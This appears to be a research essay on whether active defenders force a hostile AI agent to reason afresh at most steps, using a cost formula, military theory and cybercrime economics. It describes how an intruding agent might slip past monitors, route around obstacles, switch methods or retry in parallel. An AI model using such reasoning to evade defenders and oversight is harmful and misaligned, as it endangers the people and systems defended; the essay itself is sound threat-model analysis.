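# Does opposition from capable defenders turn routine steps into hard problems?

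## Routine steps, hard steps and what opposition can do to them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through software tools, reads the result and chooses again. A long plan can take thousands of actions. When people or other AI systems oppose the plan, some of those actions stop working as expected, and the agent has to think again. How often this happens affects what a hostile agent could do with a given amount of computing. If capable defenders force it to solve a new problem at most of its actions, rather than at a handful, each copy of the agent needs more computing, so the same hardware can run far fewer copies at once and each one moves more slowly.

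### What makes a step routine or hard

A step is one action in a longer plan, and a method is a reusable way of carrying out one kind of step. A step is routine if the agent already has a method that works for it and needs little fresh reasoning, and hard if the known methods fail and the agent must work out a new one.

Someone who drives to work by the same road every morning hardly thinks about the route. If roadworks send her down a parallel street, they delay her ten minutes, but the step stays routine because she knows how to follow a diversion sign. If a flood carries away the only bridge, no route she knows leads to the office, and she has to find out about ferries or borrow a desk on her own side of the river. That step is hard, though probably only on the first morning, since afterwards she can take the ferry.

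Computer security has the same structure. If an intruder in a company's network has a stolen password for a file server, logging in is routine. If an administrator has cancelled that password but the intruder has another, logging in is still routine, only slightly slower. It becomes hard when no method the intruder knows gives access to the server.

An obstacle makes a step hard only when it defeats every method the intruder has, so the same step can be hard for one intruder and routine for a better equipped one. Estimates of how much trouble defenders cause can easily go wrong when they rely on logs of blocked actions, because these logs count obstacles that stop the intruder together with ones the intruder can get around.

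### Why the reasoning in each step matters

Language models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word, and the number of tokens is a fair measure of how much computing a piece of reasoning takes. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) describes how a reasoning agent usually works. At every step, the model reads the accumulated record of the task, writes out its reasoning, and then issues a message or calls a tool. In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites such as shopping sites and forums. The model wrote an average of 58 reasoning tokens per step at its low effort setting, 420 at medium and 2,154 at high. From low to high, reasoning length increased 37-fold and the success rate rose from 37.4% to 45.0%.

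The higher setting was not worth the extra tokens at every step. Yang and colleagues went through successful runs to find the lowest effort that still reliably produced the right action at each step. They then trained a small second model to pick the effort level in advance. On WebArena it assigned low effort mostly to early steps, such as going to a particular forum, and high effort mostly to steps where the agent had to back out of a wrong path or change its plan. With this arrangement the agent used 45% fewer reasoning tokens than at constant high effort and did slightly better. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) similarly advises developers to use little reasoning for retrieval, formatting and routine tool calls, and more for planning, calculation and verification. No one was opposing the agents in these tests, so the results don't show how many steps a defender can make hard. They do support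 the idea that reasoning needs vary within a single task and that an agent can take advantage of this.

However, an agent's spending on a step is weak evidence of how hard the step was. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort settings on tasks that a given model solved at every setting. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, partly because the model reasoned longer in each call and partly because it made more calls. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls per task with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much with no reasoning. Token counts are also noisy. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that the most expensive runs on the same coding problem cost roughly twice as much as the cheapest.

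The number of tokens each task takes matters because whoever runs the agents has limited computing. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* treats the output of a trained model as proportional to the computing that runs it, because twice the computing runs twice as many copies. By the same reasoning, if each copy needs twice the tokens to do its job, the same computing supports half as many copies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an estimate from October 2025, puts OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and divides it by the tokens needed to match one person's working day, for which it has two quite different estimates. The combined answer is about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI calls the calculation speculative, and the hardware has grown since. Much of the interval's width comes from uncertainty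 about how many tokens a unit of work takes.

### Hardening and active defenders

Opposition comes in two forms, hardening and active defense, which affect an agent's reasoning differently. Hardening is protection that defenders put in place beforehand and that does not react to the intruder. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as reducing or manipulating attack surfaces, the points where an attacker can get at a system. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) quotes a narrower NIST definition, which covers only fixing known flaws and switching off unneeded services, but prefers to count anything that reduces vulnerabilities. An active defender is a person or an AI system that notices the intruder and changes the situation in response.

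The distinction between active and passive defence is an old one in military doctrine. In *Active Cyber Defense*, Denning and Strawser borrow it from air defence, where concealment and strong shelters are passive and shooting down an incoming missile is active. In their account, active defences act directly against specific threats, while passive defences protect more generally. A login screen that refuses a wrong password is passive, but locking the account after three failures adds an active element because it acts against a particular adversary. A firewall rule that blocks all traffic to an unused entry point is also passive, but it becomes part of an active defence if another system detects hostile traffic and rewrites the rule to block it.

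These examples show that the boundary is not sharp, and New America's *The Sliding Scale of Cyber Security* (2015) places architecture, passive defence and active defence along a continuum. The automatic lockout reacts, but always in the same way, so an intruder who knows the rule can plan around it once and keep using the plan. A human analyst who sees the intruder working around the lockout can respond in a way the intruder did not plan for.

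This section separates hardening from active defenders because hardening does not change during an attack. Hardening can produce hard steps, and very good hardening may stop an intruder altogether. But if an intruder finds a way past it, the same method works against every other machine with the same protection until someone intervenes. An active defender can block a method after seeing it used, and in principle can do so again and again. Any argument that opposition keeps an agent reasoning throughout a long plan therefore has to rest mainly on active defenders.

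### What opposition does to a step

An obstacle can require new reasoning from an attacker, slow the attacker down, or end the attempt. The NIST guide makes finer distinctions in its list of the effects that defensive measures have on an adversary. "Delay" means that the adversary gets the intended result later than planned, and "exert" means that the adversary needs more effort or resources to get it. Several other effects end the attempt: the defenders make the action impossible, ensure that it achieves nothing even if carried out, or remove the adversary's tools from the system.

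Opposition directly increases the tokens an agent uses for reasoning only when the agent has to work out something new. An agent that has to wait an hour for an account to unlock uses almost no tokens, though the delay may still ruin the plan by letting a deadline pass or giving the defenders longer to notice. When an attempt ends, token use stops too. It resumes only if the agent starts again, and then most of it may go to routine work the agent has done before.

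The extra effort that NIST describes does not always require new reasoning from the adversary, as two of its guide's examples show. In one, the defender fills a data store with valid but useless information, so the adversary must take and analyse more data. An AI agent would use more tokens, but on steps it already knows how to do. In the other, the defender strengthens moderately important systems, so the adversary has to use techniques it was saving for more valuable targets. This is a real loss to the adversary, but it doesn't have to invent anything because the techniques already exist. NIST also lists the possibility that the adversary finds the extra effort too great and gives up.

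One intervention can have several of these effects, sometimes one after another. Suppose the defenders find and remove an intruder's foothold in their network, which ends the attempt at least for the moment. If the intruder can get back in the same way, returning is routine and takes little beyond time. If the defenders have closed that route too, and the intruder knows no other, returning is a hard step. The number of removals is therefore not enough to show how much reasoning the defenders caused, because that also depends on what the intruder had left to try.

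### The cost of a plan under opposition

The argument so far fits in a short formula. Let a plan have N steps, and let opposition make a share q of them hard. A routine step costs r tokens and a hard step costs h. The (1 − q)N steps that stay routine cost r each and the qN hard ones cost h each, so the total is

N[(1 − q)r + qh].

Without opposition every step would be routine and the plan would cost Nr. Dividing the total by Nr gives the factor by which opposition multiplies the bill:

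1 + q(h/r − 1).

The ratio h/r is the amount of reasoning a hard step requires divided by the amount a routine step requires. The number of steps cancels out, leaving the product of how often steps become hard and how much more reasoning they then require. A defender can therefore increase the reasoning required either by intervening more often or by posing harder problems.

The result depends strongly on the ratio of h to r. In an invented plan of 10,000 steps, with r at 5,000 tokens and h at 5 million, the ratio is 1,000. Unopposed, the plan takes 50 million tokens. If opposition makes 0.1% of the steps hard, those ten steps take another 50 million tokens and roughly double the total. If it makes 10% hard, the total is about 5 billion tokens, some 101 times the unopposed figure, and the 9,000 steps that stayed routine account for less than 1% of it.

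Opposition raises the cost much less when the cost ratio is lower. The table shows the opposed cost as a multiple of the unopposed cost, both for the invented ratio and for a ratio of 37, the span between the low and high effort settings that Yang and colleagues measured. That span does not measure the gap between routine and hard steps, but it gives a sense of scale.

| Share of steps made hard | Cost ratio of 37 | Cost ratio of 1,000 |
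|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.04 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 11 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 101 |
| 100% | 37 | 1,000 |

If a hard step takes 1,000 times the resources of a routine one, one hard step in a thousand is enough to double the total compared with a task made up only of routine steps. At a ratio of 37, about one step in 36 has to be hard.

Dividing the available tokens by these totals gives the number of plans an operator could run. At Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion tokens a day, an operator could run the invented plan about 380,000 times a day unopposed, 190,000 times if 0.1% of steps were hard, and 3,800 times if 10% were hard. A real attacker would probably control much less than a leading laboratory's whole output, but the proportions would be the same with fewer tokens.

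At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, a routine step in the example takes 50 seconds of reasoning and a hard one takes nearly 14 hours. Running several copies in parallel could shorten the wait for a hard step, but it would not reduce the total number of tokens and might well increase it.

The formula simplifies in ways that matter later. It gives steps only two sizes, which does little harm because r and h can stand for averages. It assumes that an unopposed plan has no hard steps, but even the WebArena tasks had points where the agent needed to think at length. It also holds N fixed, whereas an agent that loses its foothold has to repeat work. If defenders end an attempt halfway through the invented plan and the agent starts again from the beginning, the repeated steps use 25 million tokens, as many as five hard steps. The total also does not depend on the order of the steps. Ten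 hard steps in a row use as many tokens as ten spread evenly through the plan, although the defenders would see the first as a long pause followed by rapid progress.

### Three views and the questions that divide them

People disagree mostly about q, and nearly as much about the cost ratio. Some hold that capable opposition makes almost every step hard. They can appeal to friction, the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the accumulated difficulties that make simple actions hard in war. Others hold that most steps stay routine even against good defenders, which would keep q close to zero. Still others hold that a defender's intervention causes a run of hard steps, after which the agent returns to routine work because it can reuse what it has solved.

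These views differ on four questions. The first is how often defenders intervene, since an active defender who does not notice the intruder changes nothing. The second is how much an intervention hinders the intruder, and whether it does so by requiring new reasoning, causing delay or ending the attempt. The third is whether preparation can replace reasoning. An agent might follow a prepared strategy, computed before the contest and carried out with little further thought, or a clever opponent might make any such strategy useless. The fourth is how long a method lasts, which depends on the countermeasure cycle (the time from a method's first use to the defender's effective answer) and on how many steps the agent can complete before that answer arrives.

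## The view that opposition makes almost every step hard

Some people expect opposition to make almost every step hard, which would put q close to 1. Soldiers held this view long before anyone applied it to software. The argument is that a step is routine when the situation resembles the one in which the agent learned its method. An opponent who keeps deliberately changing the situation removes that resemblance, so an agent with a long plan ends up improvising most of it, and its total cost rises by nearly the whole cost ratio.

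### Friction and the enemy who reacts

Clausewitz wrote in *On War*, which was unfinished when he died in 1831, that everything in war is very simple, but "the simplest thing is difficult". He compares the general to a traveller who expects to finish an easy stretch of high road before night, but finds no horses, or only bad ones, at the second-to-last station. The country turns hilly, the road gets worse, darkness falls, and he is glad to reach a miserable lodging. Friction can arise anywhere in an army, unlike in a machine, where it is confined to a few points, because an army consists of individuals and even the least important man in a battalion can hold it up. Fog keeps a battery from firing at the right moment, and rain turns a three-hour march into one of eight hours. Clausewitz compares acting in war to walking in water, where an ordinary movement becomes difficult.

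In the book's opening chapter, Clausewitz describes war as a collision between two hostile bodies, never the action of a living power on a lifeless mass. Unlike a river being bridged, an enemy general studies his opponent, and he may win as long as he is undefeated. The strong view follows quite naturally from the two chapters together, because friction already disturbs every action and an intelligent enemy adds to it wherever it will hurt most. The American fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd wanted that second part made explicit. RealClearWorld's *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (2023) reproduces notes he pencilled on Clausewitz, in which he asks why a commander should only overcome his own friction and not also magnify the adversary's.

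Clausewitz's text supports less than this, however, because his word "difficult" also covers routine steps that take longer, which are not "hard" in the sense used here. The traveller doesn't have to invent anything; he takes the bad horses and arrives late. The battalion caught in the rain marches for eight hours the same way it would have marched for three, and a man wading through water still knows how to walk.

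The reciprocal actions in Clausewitz's opening chapter are also about effort. Each side uses more force because the other might, each must try to disarm the other or risk being disarmed, and each raises its exertions to outdo the other's. They can do all of this with methods both have known for years. Clausewitz also did not think that this escalation usually reaches its extreme. He points out that in many wars fighting took up by far the smallest part of the time, and that opponents can judge each other's future conduct from what they are and do today. A side that can partly predict its enemy's behaviour can partly prepare for it.

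### Luttwak's two roads

The strategist Edward Luttwak gives a reason why a reacting enemy would force new thinking and not just more effort: the qualities that make a method attractive also make it predictable. In the central passage of his book *Strategy* (first published in 1987), quoted in the magazine Hungarian Conservative, he gives the example of choosing between a paved road and a bad one. In peacetime nobody hesitates. In war the bad road may be better because the enemy has left it unguarded, and the good road may be worse because the enemy expects an army to use it.

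An agent's routine methods are the ones that have worked before, so they are also the ones defenders are most likely to have seen. Against a perfectly attentive opponent, none of them would still work. Luttwak (2002), in a talk about the book *Strategy*, says that even the simplest thing is very difficult in strategy because it deals with live, reacting people. Clausewitz wrote nearly the same sentence, but he attributed the difficulty mostly to the weather rather than the enemy. Luttwak thinks success also creates difficulty on a larger scale. A commander who keeps winning by the same formula alarms neutrals and brings his enemies new allies, until he passes what Luttwak calls the culminating point and collapses.

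But the commander has to think of using the bad road only once, and after that his troops march along it as they would along any other. He does lose fighting power by attacking at night, in bad weather or without proper preparation, according to the reviewer in Reason's *The Paradoxes of War*. So one reversal in the plan can lead to many slow but routine steps in carrying it out.

Luttwak's account of surprise weakens the strong view further. Luttwak says surprise is when the other side is not reacting, which suspends the whole predicament of conflict for a while. An attacker who makes sacrifices to achieve surprise gains a stretch of unopposed steps. Opponents also have limited attention. According to Hungarian Conservative, efforts to counter one feared weapon can distract an enemy from a lesser one, which does serious damage because nobody prepared for it. The reversal applies to methods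 the opponent is watching, so it would apply to almost every step only if the opponent watched almost everything.

### Why better technology has not removed friction

Barry Watts, a retired US Air Force officer who helped write the Air Force's survey of the 1991 Gulf War, argues in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004) that sensors and computers have not made Clausewitz's point obsolete. In the Gulf War, a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait with some of the most advanced weapons then in existence. But on the second and third nights, low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft. After three days, commanders ordered their aircraft to fly higher to escape Iraqi guns and heat-seeking missiles, which made unguided bombing much less accurate until the ground offensive began five weeks later.

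The best example for the strong view is Iraq's nuclear programme. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the Iraqis concluded that any reactor was too easy a target. They switched to enriching uranium by three methods in parallel, and scattered and hid the work. Ten years later the coalition had bombs that could hit a chosen building, but by the last days of the Gulf War its planners had identified fewer than half of the sites, and they failed to eliminate the programme. In Luttwak's terms, precision moved the problem from hitting something to knowing what to hit. The Iraqi reaction made the coalition's best method nearly useless without degrading the method itself, and the coalition did not solve the hard problem of finding the sites.

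Watts also draws on two series of mock air battles that American pilots flew over Nevada in the late 1970s. An officer who worked on the data concluded that small hardware advantages tended to disappear as opponents adapted. In one of the series, he found, human interactions influenced the results five times as much as variables such as the ratio of forces. From 1981 the Air Force ran simulator trials, designed for more than 1,200 engagements, in which one side had a new radar-guided missile that it could fire from beyond visual range. That side had better exchange ratios overall, but the most important factor was still situation awareness, meaning a pilot's grasp of where everyone is, what they are doing and where they will be next. Watts concludes that technology can shift the balance of friction between opponents but is unlikely to abolish it. NOSI's *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century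 War* (2024), a notice of an article in the US Naval War College Review, reaches a similar conclusion about more recent sensors, networks and autonomous systems, which appear to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others.

None of this shows that most actions need fresh thought, and one of Watts's own figures suggests that they don't. In 112 air engagements over Southeast Asia between December 1971 and January 1973, 81% of the crews that were shot down either did not know they were under attack or found out too late to defend themselves. Even in air combat, one of the most contested activities, the typical kill was against a crew that had not reacted. The victims suffered enormous friction, but it didn't require much reasoning from them. A crew that notices a missile in its last second has almost no options left, and its attempt ends. The change of bombing altitude in the Gulf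 was similar in that commanders made one decision, and pilots then flew familiar attacks for five weeks with worse results.

### The attacker's work factor

Security engineers call the effort needed to get past a protection its work factor. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that engineers still use as a starting point, includes work factor among its design principles. The strong view can be stated in terms of work factor. If defenders can raise it for every mechanism in a network, and raise it again whenever an intruder gets through, then no step stays easy.

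Passwords show both why this view is attractive and where it goes wrong. Four lower-case letters allow 456,976 combinations. Trying them all takes a little over five days at one guess a second, and less than half a second at a million guesses a second. Each extra letter multiplies the work by 26 and takes the defender almost no effort to add. But all this work is repetition. A program runs the same loop for longer, and the language model that started it uses no extra tokens while it runs. Raising a work factor therefore usually delays an intruder or stops one altogether.

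When repetition becomes hopeless, an intruder starts to reason and looks for a way around the work. An error in the program that checks the password makes the password's length irrelevant. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a modern restatement, notes that Saltzer and Schroeder regarded the work factor as a principle from physical security that applies only "imperfectly" to computers. People can predict fairly well how long a vault door will resist drilling, but not how long it will take to find a flaw in a program. So here too the strong view depends on active defenders, who would have to respond to each such discovery with a change that makes the intruder start looking again. Each change would take their attention.

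### Agents that recover badly

Another argument is that opposition may hinder the first dangerous AI agents more than it hinders human attackers, even if it interrupts both equally often. The first agents able to do serious harm will probably be only just capable of it, and some people who discuss AI takeover suspect that they will be worse at planning than at most other things. Language-model agents have had particular trouble when a plan goes wrong halfway, and the first dangerous agents may share this weakness.

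To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that defenders make 5% of the steps hard, and that a hard step takes 10 times as much effort as a routine one for a person and 1,000 times as much for the agent. Opposition then multiplies the person's effort by 1.45 and the agent's by about 51. Nobody seems to have measured the two ratios on the same opposed task. In the WebArena results of Yang and colleagues, high effort went mostly to changes of course, which fits the argument, but those tests had no human for comparison and no opponent.

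An agent that recovers badly may also fail where a better one would succeed by using more resources. If a plan has ten hard steps and the agent solves each with a probability of 80%, it gets through all ten about 11% of the time, so the operator needs roughly nine attempts for every success, though some attempts will end early and use few resources. Defenders can greatly hinder such an agent by making only a few steps hard, but that doesn't mean they make almost every step hard.

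One reply to the argument as a whole is that it is about early agents, so it would no longer hold if agents learned to recover. Another is that it assumes an agent depends on one plan at a time. People need a simple strategy they can coordinate around, while software has far more working memory and might pursue many plans at once, so losing one would matter less. Some programs also do little extra work when they replan. A chess program calculates afresh at every move, so an unexpected reply takes about as much work as an expected one, and the share of surprising moves hardly affects the total. Language-model agents don't work this way, and it isn't clear that they will.

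### How much of the friction comes from the opponent

The most damaging objection to the military version is that the enemy causes only part of the friction. Watts sorts Clausewitz's remarks into eight sources of friction: danger, physical exertion, uncertain information, resistance within one's own forces, chance, physical and political limits on force, unpredictable interaction with the enemy, and a mismatch between ends and means. Only one of the eight is interaction with the enemy, though the enemy also creates the danger and can make the information worse. The coalition's chief air planner in 1991 called the weather his "number-one problem". An American general who helped plan the bombing of Germany in the Second World War judged weather a greater obstacle than the German air force.

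Bad weather, broken equipment and planners' mistakes also disrupt plans that nobody opposes. This friction belongs in the baseline, and a capable defender does not add to it just by being there. Some other sources of friction may not carry over to AI agents. Software does not get tired or frightened, although a large group of agents can get in one another's way, much as the parts of an army do.

One possible reply is that Clausewitz's friction can't be divided this way. A writer in War on the Rocks, defending Clausewitz against Boyd's criticism, describes friction as a condition that arises from the clash itself and hampers everything done within it. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask which part the enemy caused. Clausewitz gives this some support in *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, where he groups danger, exertion, information and friction in the narrow sense under a single "general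 friction". The reply has some merit, because a battalion that arrives five hours late has a problem mainly because an enemy can use the five hours. But the enemy must notice the delay and act on it, so the reply again depends on how often that happens.

### When small disturbances combine

The better reply is that disturbances add up. Each may be trivial, but a long plan depends on its parts fitting together, so it can fail even when no step was very difficult. Watts's example is the coalition's ground offensive in 1991, which was meant to destroy the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. The plan called for Marines to hold the Iraqis in the east while heavy armoured units swept round from the west. The sweep needed seven to ten days, but the Marines, who had learned in January how weak the Iraqis were, had revised their plan to reach Kuwait City in three. Commanders brought the sweep forward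 by most of a day, but one of its two corps halted for the first night. The weather was among the worst of the war, and the Iraqis, whom the coalition had expected to stand and fight, began to withdraw on the second night. By the fourth day the theatre commander did not know where his leading units were, and enough of the Republican Guard escaped to threaten Kuwait again in 1994.

So friction kept the coalition from achieving the plan's main purpose, even while it was winning the fighting by a huge margin with methods its soldiers had practised. Watts notes that army commanders largely kept to the original idea of driving straight into the Republican Guard when they could have encircled it first. The offensive fell short partly because nobody replanned it, so it is hard to describe as a case of opposition forcing constant new reasoning.

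How well this argument supports the strong view depends on how many steps each failure disrupts. Suppose a plan has 10,000 steps, each with a one in a thousand chance of going wrong. On average ten steps will fail, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000, so the plan will almost certainly not run as written. If each failure disrupts only its own step, 0.1% of the steps are affected. If it disrupts a run of 10 steps, including the one that failed, the share is about 1%. It rises to about 9.5% for a run of 100 and about 60% for a run of 1,000. Even if every failure disrupted all the steps after it, about 10% of the plan would be unaffected, because on average the first failure comes about 1,000 steps in.

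The strong view therefore holds only if disturbances are frequent or if they ruin the intruder's methods for a very long stretch of later steps. The second is possible, and a defender who replaces the whole network the intruder has been studying comes close to it. But many disturbances only delay later steps without changing how to do them. Planners can also build in slack. Hungarian Conservative quotes Luttwak in favour of solutions that are less than optimal but more resilient, because an opponent will try to circumvent whatever one does. An agent that expects opposition could likewise give up some efficiency for a plan whose parts depend less on one another.

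Clausewitz's remedy for friction is experience. He writes that a practised officer's judgement has become habit, so the officer sees at once, in small matters as well as great ones, that a given course will not suit. On this account, friction may affect every action in a war and still require little deliberation in most of them, provided the army has met the same kinds of trouble before, in battle or in drill.

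## The view that most steps stay routine

Armies work hard to produce the habit of judgement that Clausewitz admired, training soldiers to deliberate less when they meet a fierce enemy. This counts against the view that opposition makes almost every step hard, because if it did, armies would train soldiers to deliberate more. People who expect q to stay close to zero can start from this practice and add four reasons why an intruder in a network could work in much the same way: defenders miss most of what an intruder does, an intruder can go around resistance, an agent with many methods can switch between them, and many copies can try at once.

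### Battle drills

The U.S. Army's *FM 7-0 Training* (2021) defines a battle drill as a collective action in which soldiers and leaders rapidly take in information, decide, and "execute without a deliberate decision-making process". The Army handbook chapter *Battle Drills* (2014) adds that drills need few orders from leaders, are standard throughout the Army, and apply to platoons (around 40 soldiers) or smaller units. Task & Purpose, a military news site, counts 14 drills that the Army expects every soldier to know. When a squad comes under fire, for example, its soldiers take cover and shoot back before anyone tells them to.

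The main reason to train people this way is that a squad under fire has only seconds to act. A shared drill also saves the leader from explaining a plan over the noise. According to the U.S. Army's *10th Combat Aviation Brigade's Performance Under Pressure Protocol*, acute stress also narrows attention and makes it harder for soldiers to recall procedures they still know, so they should rehearse in the same agitated state.

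Somebody still had to work out what a squad should do under fire, but drill lets them do it before the fight, when there is no hurry and one solution can serve thousands of squads. Equilibrium strategies in game theory extend this idea, since a player can compute them before the contest. The Army also tells units in its training manual to practise their most important tasks in poor visibility, with bad communications, after losing key leaders and amid unexpected changes. A platoon that has trained this way treats a dead radio as another variation of a task it has practised.

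The argument from stress doesn't apply to AI agents, because software doesn't panic, but the argument from time does. In the invented plan used earlier, a hard step took nearly 14 hours of reasoning, while a defender who has spotted an intruder may need only minutes to close an account. An agent in that position loses the account unless it has a method ready, so a low q doesn't mean that the plan is succeeding.

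Drill has limits even in the Army. CIMSEC's *Preventing the Collapse* describes brigades in their first 48 hours at the National Training Center, where the Army stages mock battles against a strong opponent. Any contact with the enemy spreads confusion through the brigade, the attack loses its tempo and command posts become paralysed. The squads have practised their drills, but no squad drill solves the problem of coordinating several thousand people after a surprise. Someone who holds the routine view could reply that q counts steps, and that a few hard decisions at headquarters accompany thousands of familiar actions below. That is fair, but when a brigade is paralysed, it takes fewer of those familiar actions too.

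### What defenders miss

Intruders are difficult to notice because hostile actions are rare among harmless ones. Suppose a company's systems record a million actions a day, and ten of them are an intruder's. A monitoring program that flags 90% of hostile actions and only 0.1% of harmless ones will produce nine correct alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones. If the analysts have time to examine 100 alarms, they will on average look at about one of the intruder's ten actions, and the other nine will go ahead unopposed.

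In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley works through the same arithmetic for a thief looking for people worth robbing. If one person in 10,000 is worth the trouble and the thief needs one success in 20 attempts, he needs a sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. Few real tests come near this. By the figures Herley cites, mammograms flag women who have cancer about 14.5 times as often as women who don't.

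Capable AI defenders weaken this argument more than the other three. A company that can afford enough of them could have all 1,000 alarms examined, and an intruder with a plan of 10,000 steps would give them thousands of chances to notice it. They would still have to avoid acting on false alarms, since locking an account after every alarm would lock out about 110 innocent users for each hostile action caught. But noticing an intruder once may be enough to remove it. The argument supports only the claim that people short of time will leave most steps alone.

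### Ways round an obstacle

An intruder who meets resistance can often go around it. *Defense At Hyperscale* (Healey, 2016) quotes *Computers at Risk*, a 1991 American report, which pointed out that an attacker needs to find only one weakness while the defender must prepare for all of them. Suppose a company protects the server that holds its designs very well, but copies also sit on an engineer's laptop and with a supplier. An intruder who can't get into the server can try the laptop with a method it already knows. If this takes 20 extra routine steps, at the 5,000 tokens each assumed earlier, it uses 100,000 tokens, a fiftieth of what one hard step uses.

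Some plans have a step that attackers can't avoid. Herley's example is bank fraud. Thieves can steal passwords cheaply and in bulk, but banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them. The thieves therefore need "money mules", people who accept a transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits the amount of fraud.

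The shortage of mules costs the thieves a lot of money but requires little new thinking, because they recruit each mule the same way. They would face a hard step only if mules stopped working altogether. Bottlenecks are good places to defend, and a defender who controls one may stop a plan while leaving q almost unchanged.

### Switching between methods

A third possibility is to stay on the same route and use a different method. In *Training Battalions to Fight and Win in LSCO*, Garlick and Devine (2025) want to extend drill to battalions, units of several hundred soldiers or more, for large-scale combat operations (LSCO). A brigade should get 24 hours to plan, but in exercises divisions often change its task less than 12 hours before it has to act. The two officers propose a playbook of at least seven prepared operations, such as a frontal attack or an attack from the left or right flank.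 The commander would call each one with a single word over the radio.

The idea comes from the University of Oregon's American football team, whose coach gave up looking for the perfect play so that his players could start the next one before the defenders were ready. This suggests that routine action also reduces how often defenders intervene, since a fast opponent leaves them less time to respond.

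A large repertoire of methods helps the agent more if the defender's changes defeat methods independently than if they defeat many at once. If a change has a 50% chance of defeating any given method, independently of the others, then ten methods all fail together only once in 1,024 cases. But methods often depend on the same thing, and ten that rely on the same stolen password help little more than one. A company that replaces its whole network may also defeat all ten at once. If one change in 100 is like this, at least 1% of changes will leave the agent with a hard step, however many methods it knows.

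Switching also takes some thought. Garlick and Devine warn that a play is only a template, and that staffs must still update the maps and adapt the play to the terrain. An agent would also have to recognise the situation and fit the method to it. That probably takes more reasoning than repeating the last action, but much less than inventing a method.

### Many attempts at once

An operator with many copies of an agent can sometimes repeat a known method until it works, instead of working out why it failed. If the method works with probability p, it takes 1/p attempts on average to succeed. If each attempt uses r tokens and a hard step uses h, repetition uses fewer tokens whenever p is greater than r/h. With the invented ratio of 1,000 between h and r, repetition uses fewer tokens even if the method works only once in 500 attempts. At one success in 100, the attempts use about 500,000 tokens,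 a tenth of a hard step, and copies working in parallel could finish them in about a minute.

Spammers already work like this. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reports a talk in which Herley explained that when costs grow more slowly than rewards, "you attack everyone as often as possible".

However, repetition helps only when attempts can turn out differently. If a server's hardening defeats a method, a thousand copies using that method on the server will fail just as one would. Outcomes can vary when success depends partly on chance, such as whether a particular person opens a message, or when the copies can spread over many different targets.

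### Scalable and targeted attacks

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) covers the economics of this. The cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on the number of people attacked, so doubling that number much less than doubles the cost. A non-scalable, or targeted, attack takes effort for each victim, so twice as many victims cost twice as much. Slides for a reading group on the paper give an example based on a real spam campaign, which sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. Assuming the campaign also cost $2,800, an attacker who spends an hour on each victim, at the American minimum wage, could reach 386 people for the same money, about 900,000 times fewer.

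To earn as much as the spammer, the targeted attacker must succeed more often or take more from each victim, and these two advantages multiplied together must match the spammer's advantage in reach. Succeeding more often isn't nearly enough. Herley cites an experiment in which personalised fraudulent emails fooled 72% of recipients and generic ones 16%, a 4.5-fold improvement. So the targeted attacker has to pick out people who are worth far more than average, and there are few of them. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* reports that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

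On the routine view, so much crime involves so little ingenuity because routine methods are profitable when targets are many and weak, while attention to individual targets loses money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is the name of her dog. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into an account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

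The same reasoning counts against the routine view once the attacker needs a particular target. An agent whose plan requires access to one bank or one government network can't settle for whoever answers an email. Valuable targets are the ones worth attacking individually, and their value also gives their owners reason to spend money defending them. Herley's later paper also covers only criminals who want a profit. An agent that wants control of a certain system and doesn't mind losing money has no reason to stop when the attack becomes unprofitable.

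Individual effort doesn't always require new reasoning, though. Looking up where somebody went to school, one of Herley's examples of effort that doesn't scale, is tedious for a person but routine. AI agents may make this kind of work much cheaper. If a tailored attempt took 50,000 tokens at an assumed price of $5 per million, it would cost 25 cents, and $2,800 would pay for 11,200 attempts instead of 386. The cost would still grow in proportion to the number of victims, so the attack would remain non-scalable in Herley's sense. Attacking a well-defended target therefore takes individual effort, some of it routine research and some of it invention, but Herley's model doesn't measure how much of each.

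### Weak targets in the record

Records of successful attacks are biased evidence for the routine view, because the successes come mostly from places where known methods worked. Suppose attackers make 900 attempts on weak targets and succeed in half, and make 100 attempts on strong targets and succeed in two. Weak targets account for 450 of the 452 successes, so the average success will look routine even if both successes against strong targets took months of invention. Allodi (2018) describes a similar bias in data on attacks in general. Most of the data concern untargeted attacks, which use a fixed set of tools against all internet users, while targeted attackers adapt their tools to the system they want to enter.

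One reply is that a hostile AI system would choose its targets too. If its plan needs a thousand computers and any thousand will do, it will take the weak ones, so records dominated by weak targets describe its situation fairly well. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* makes a related point about defence: most assets escape exploitation because nobody targets them, not because they are impossible to break into.

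The records also omit intrusions that nobody noticed. Active defenders did nothing in those cases, so leaving them out makes intruders' work look more contested than it was. It is hard to say which of the two biases is larger.

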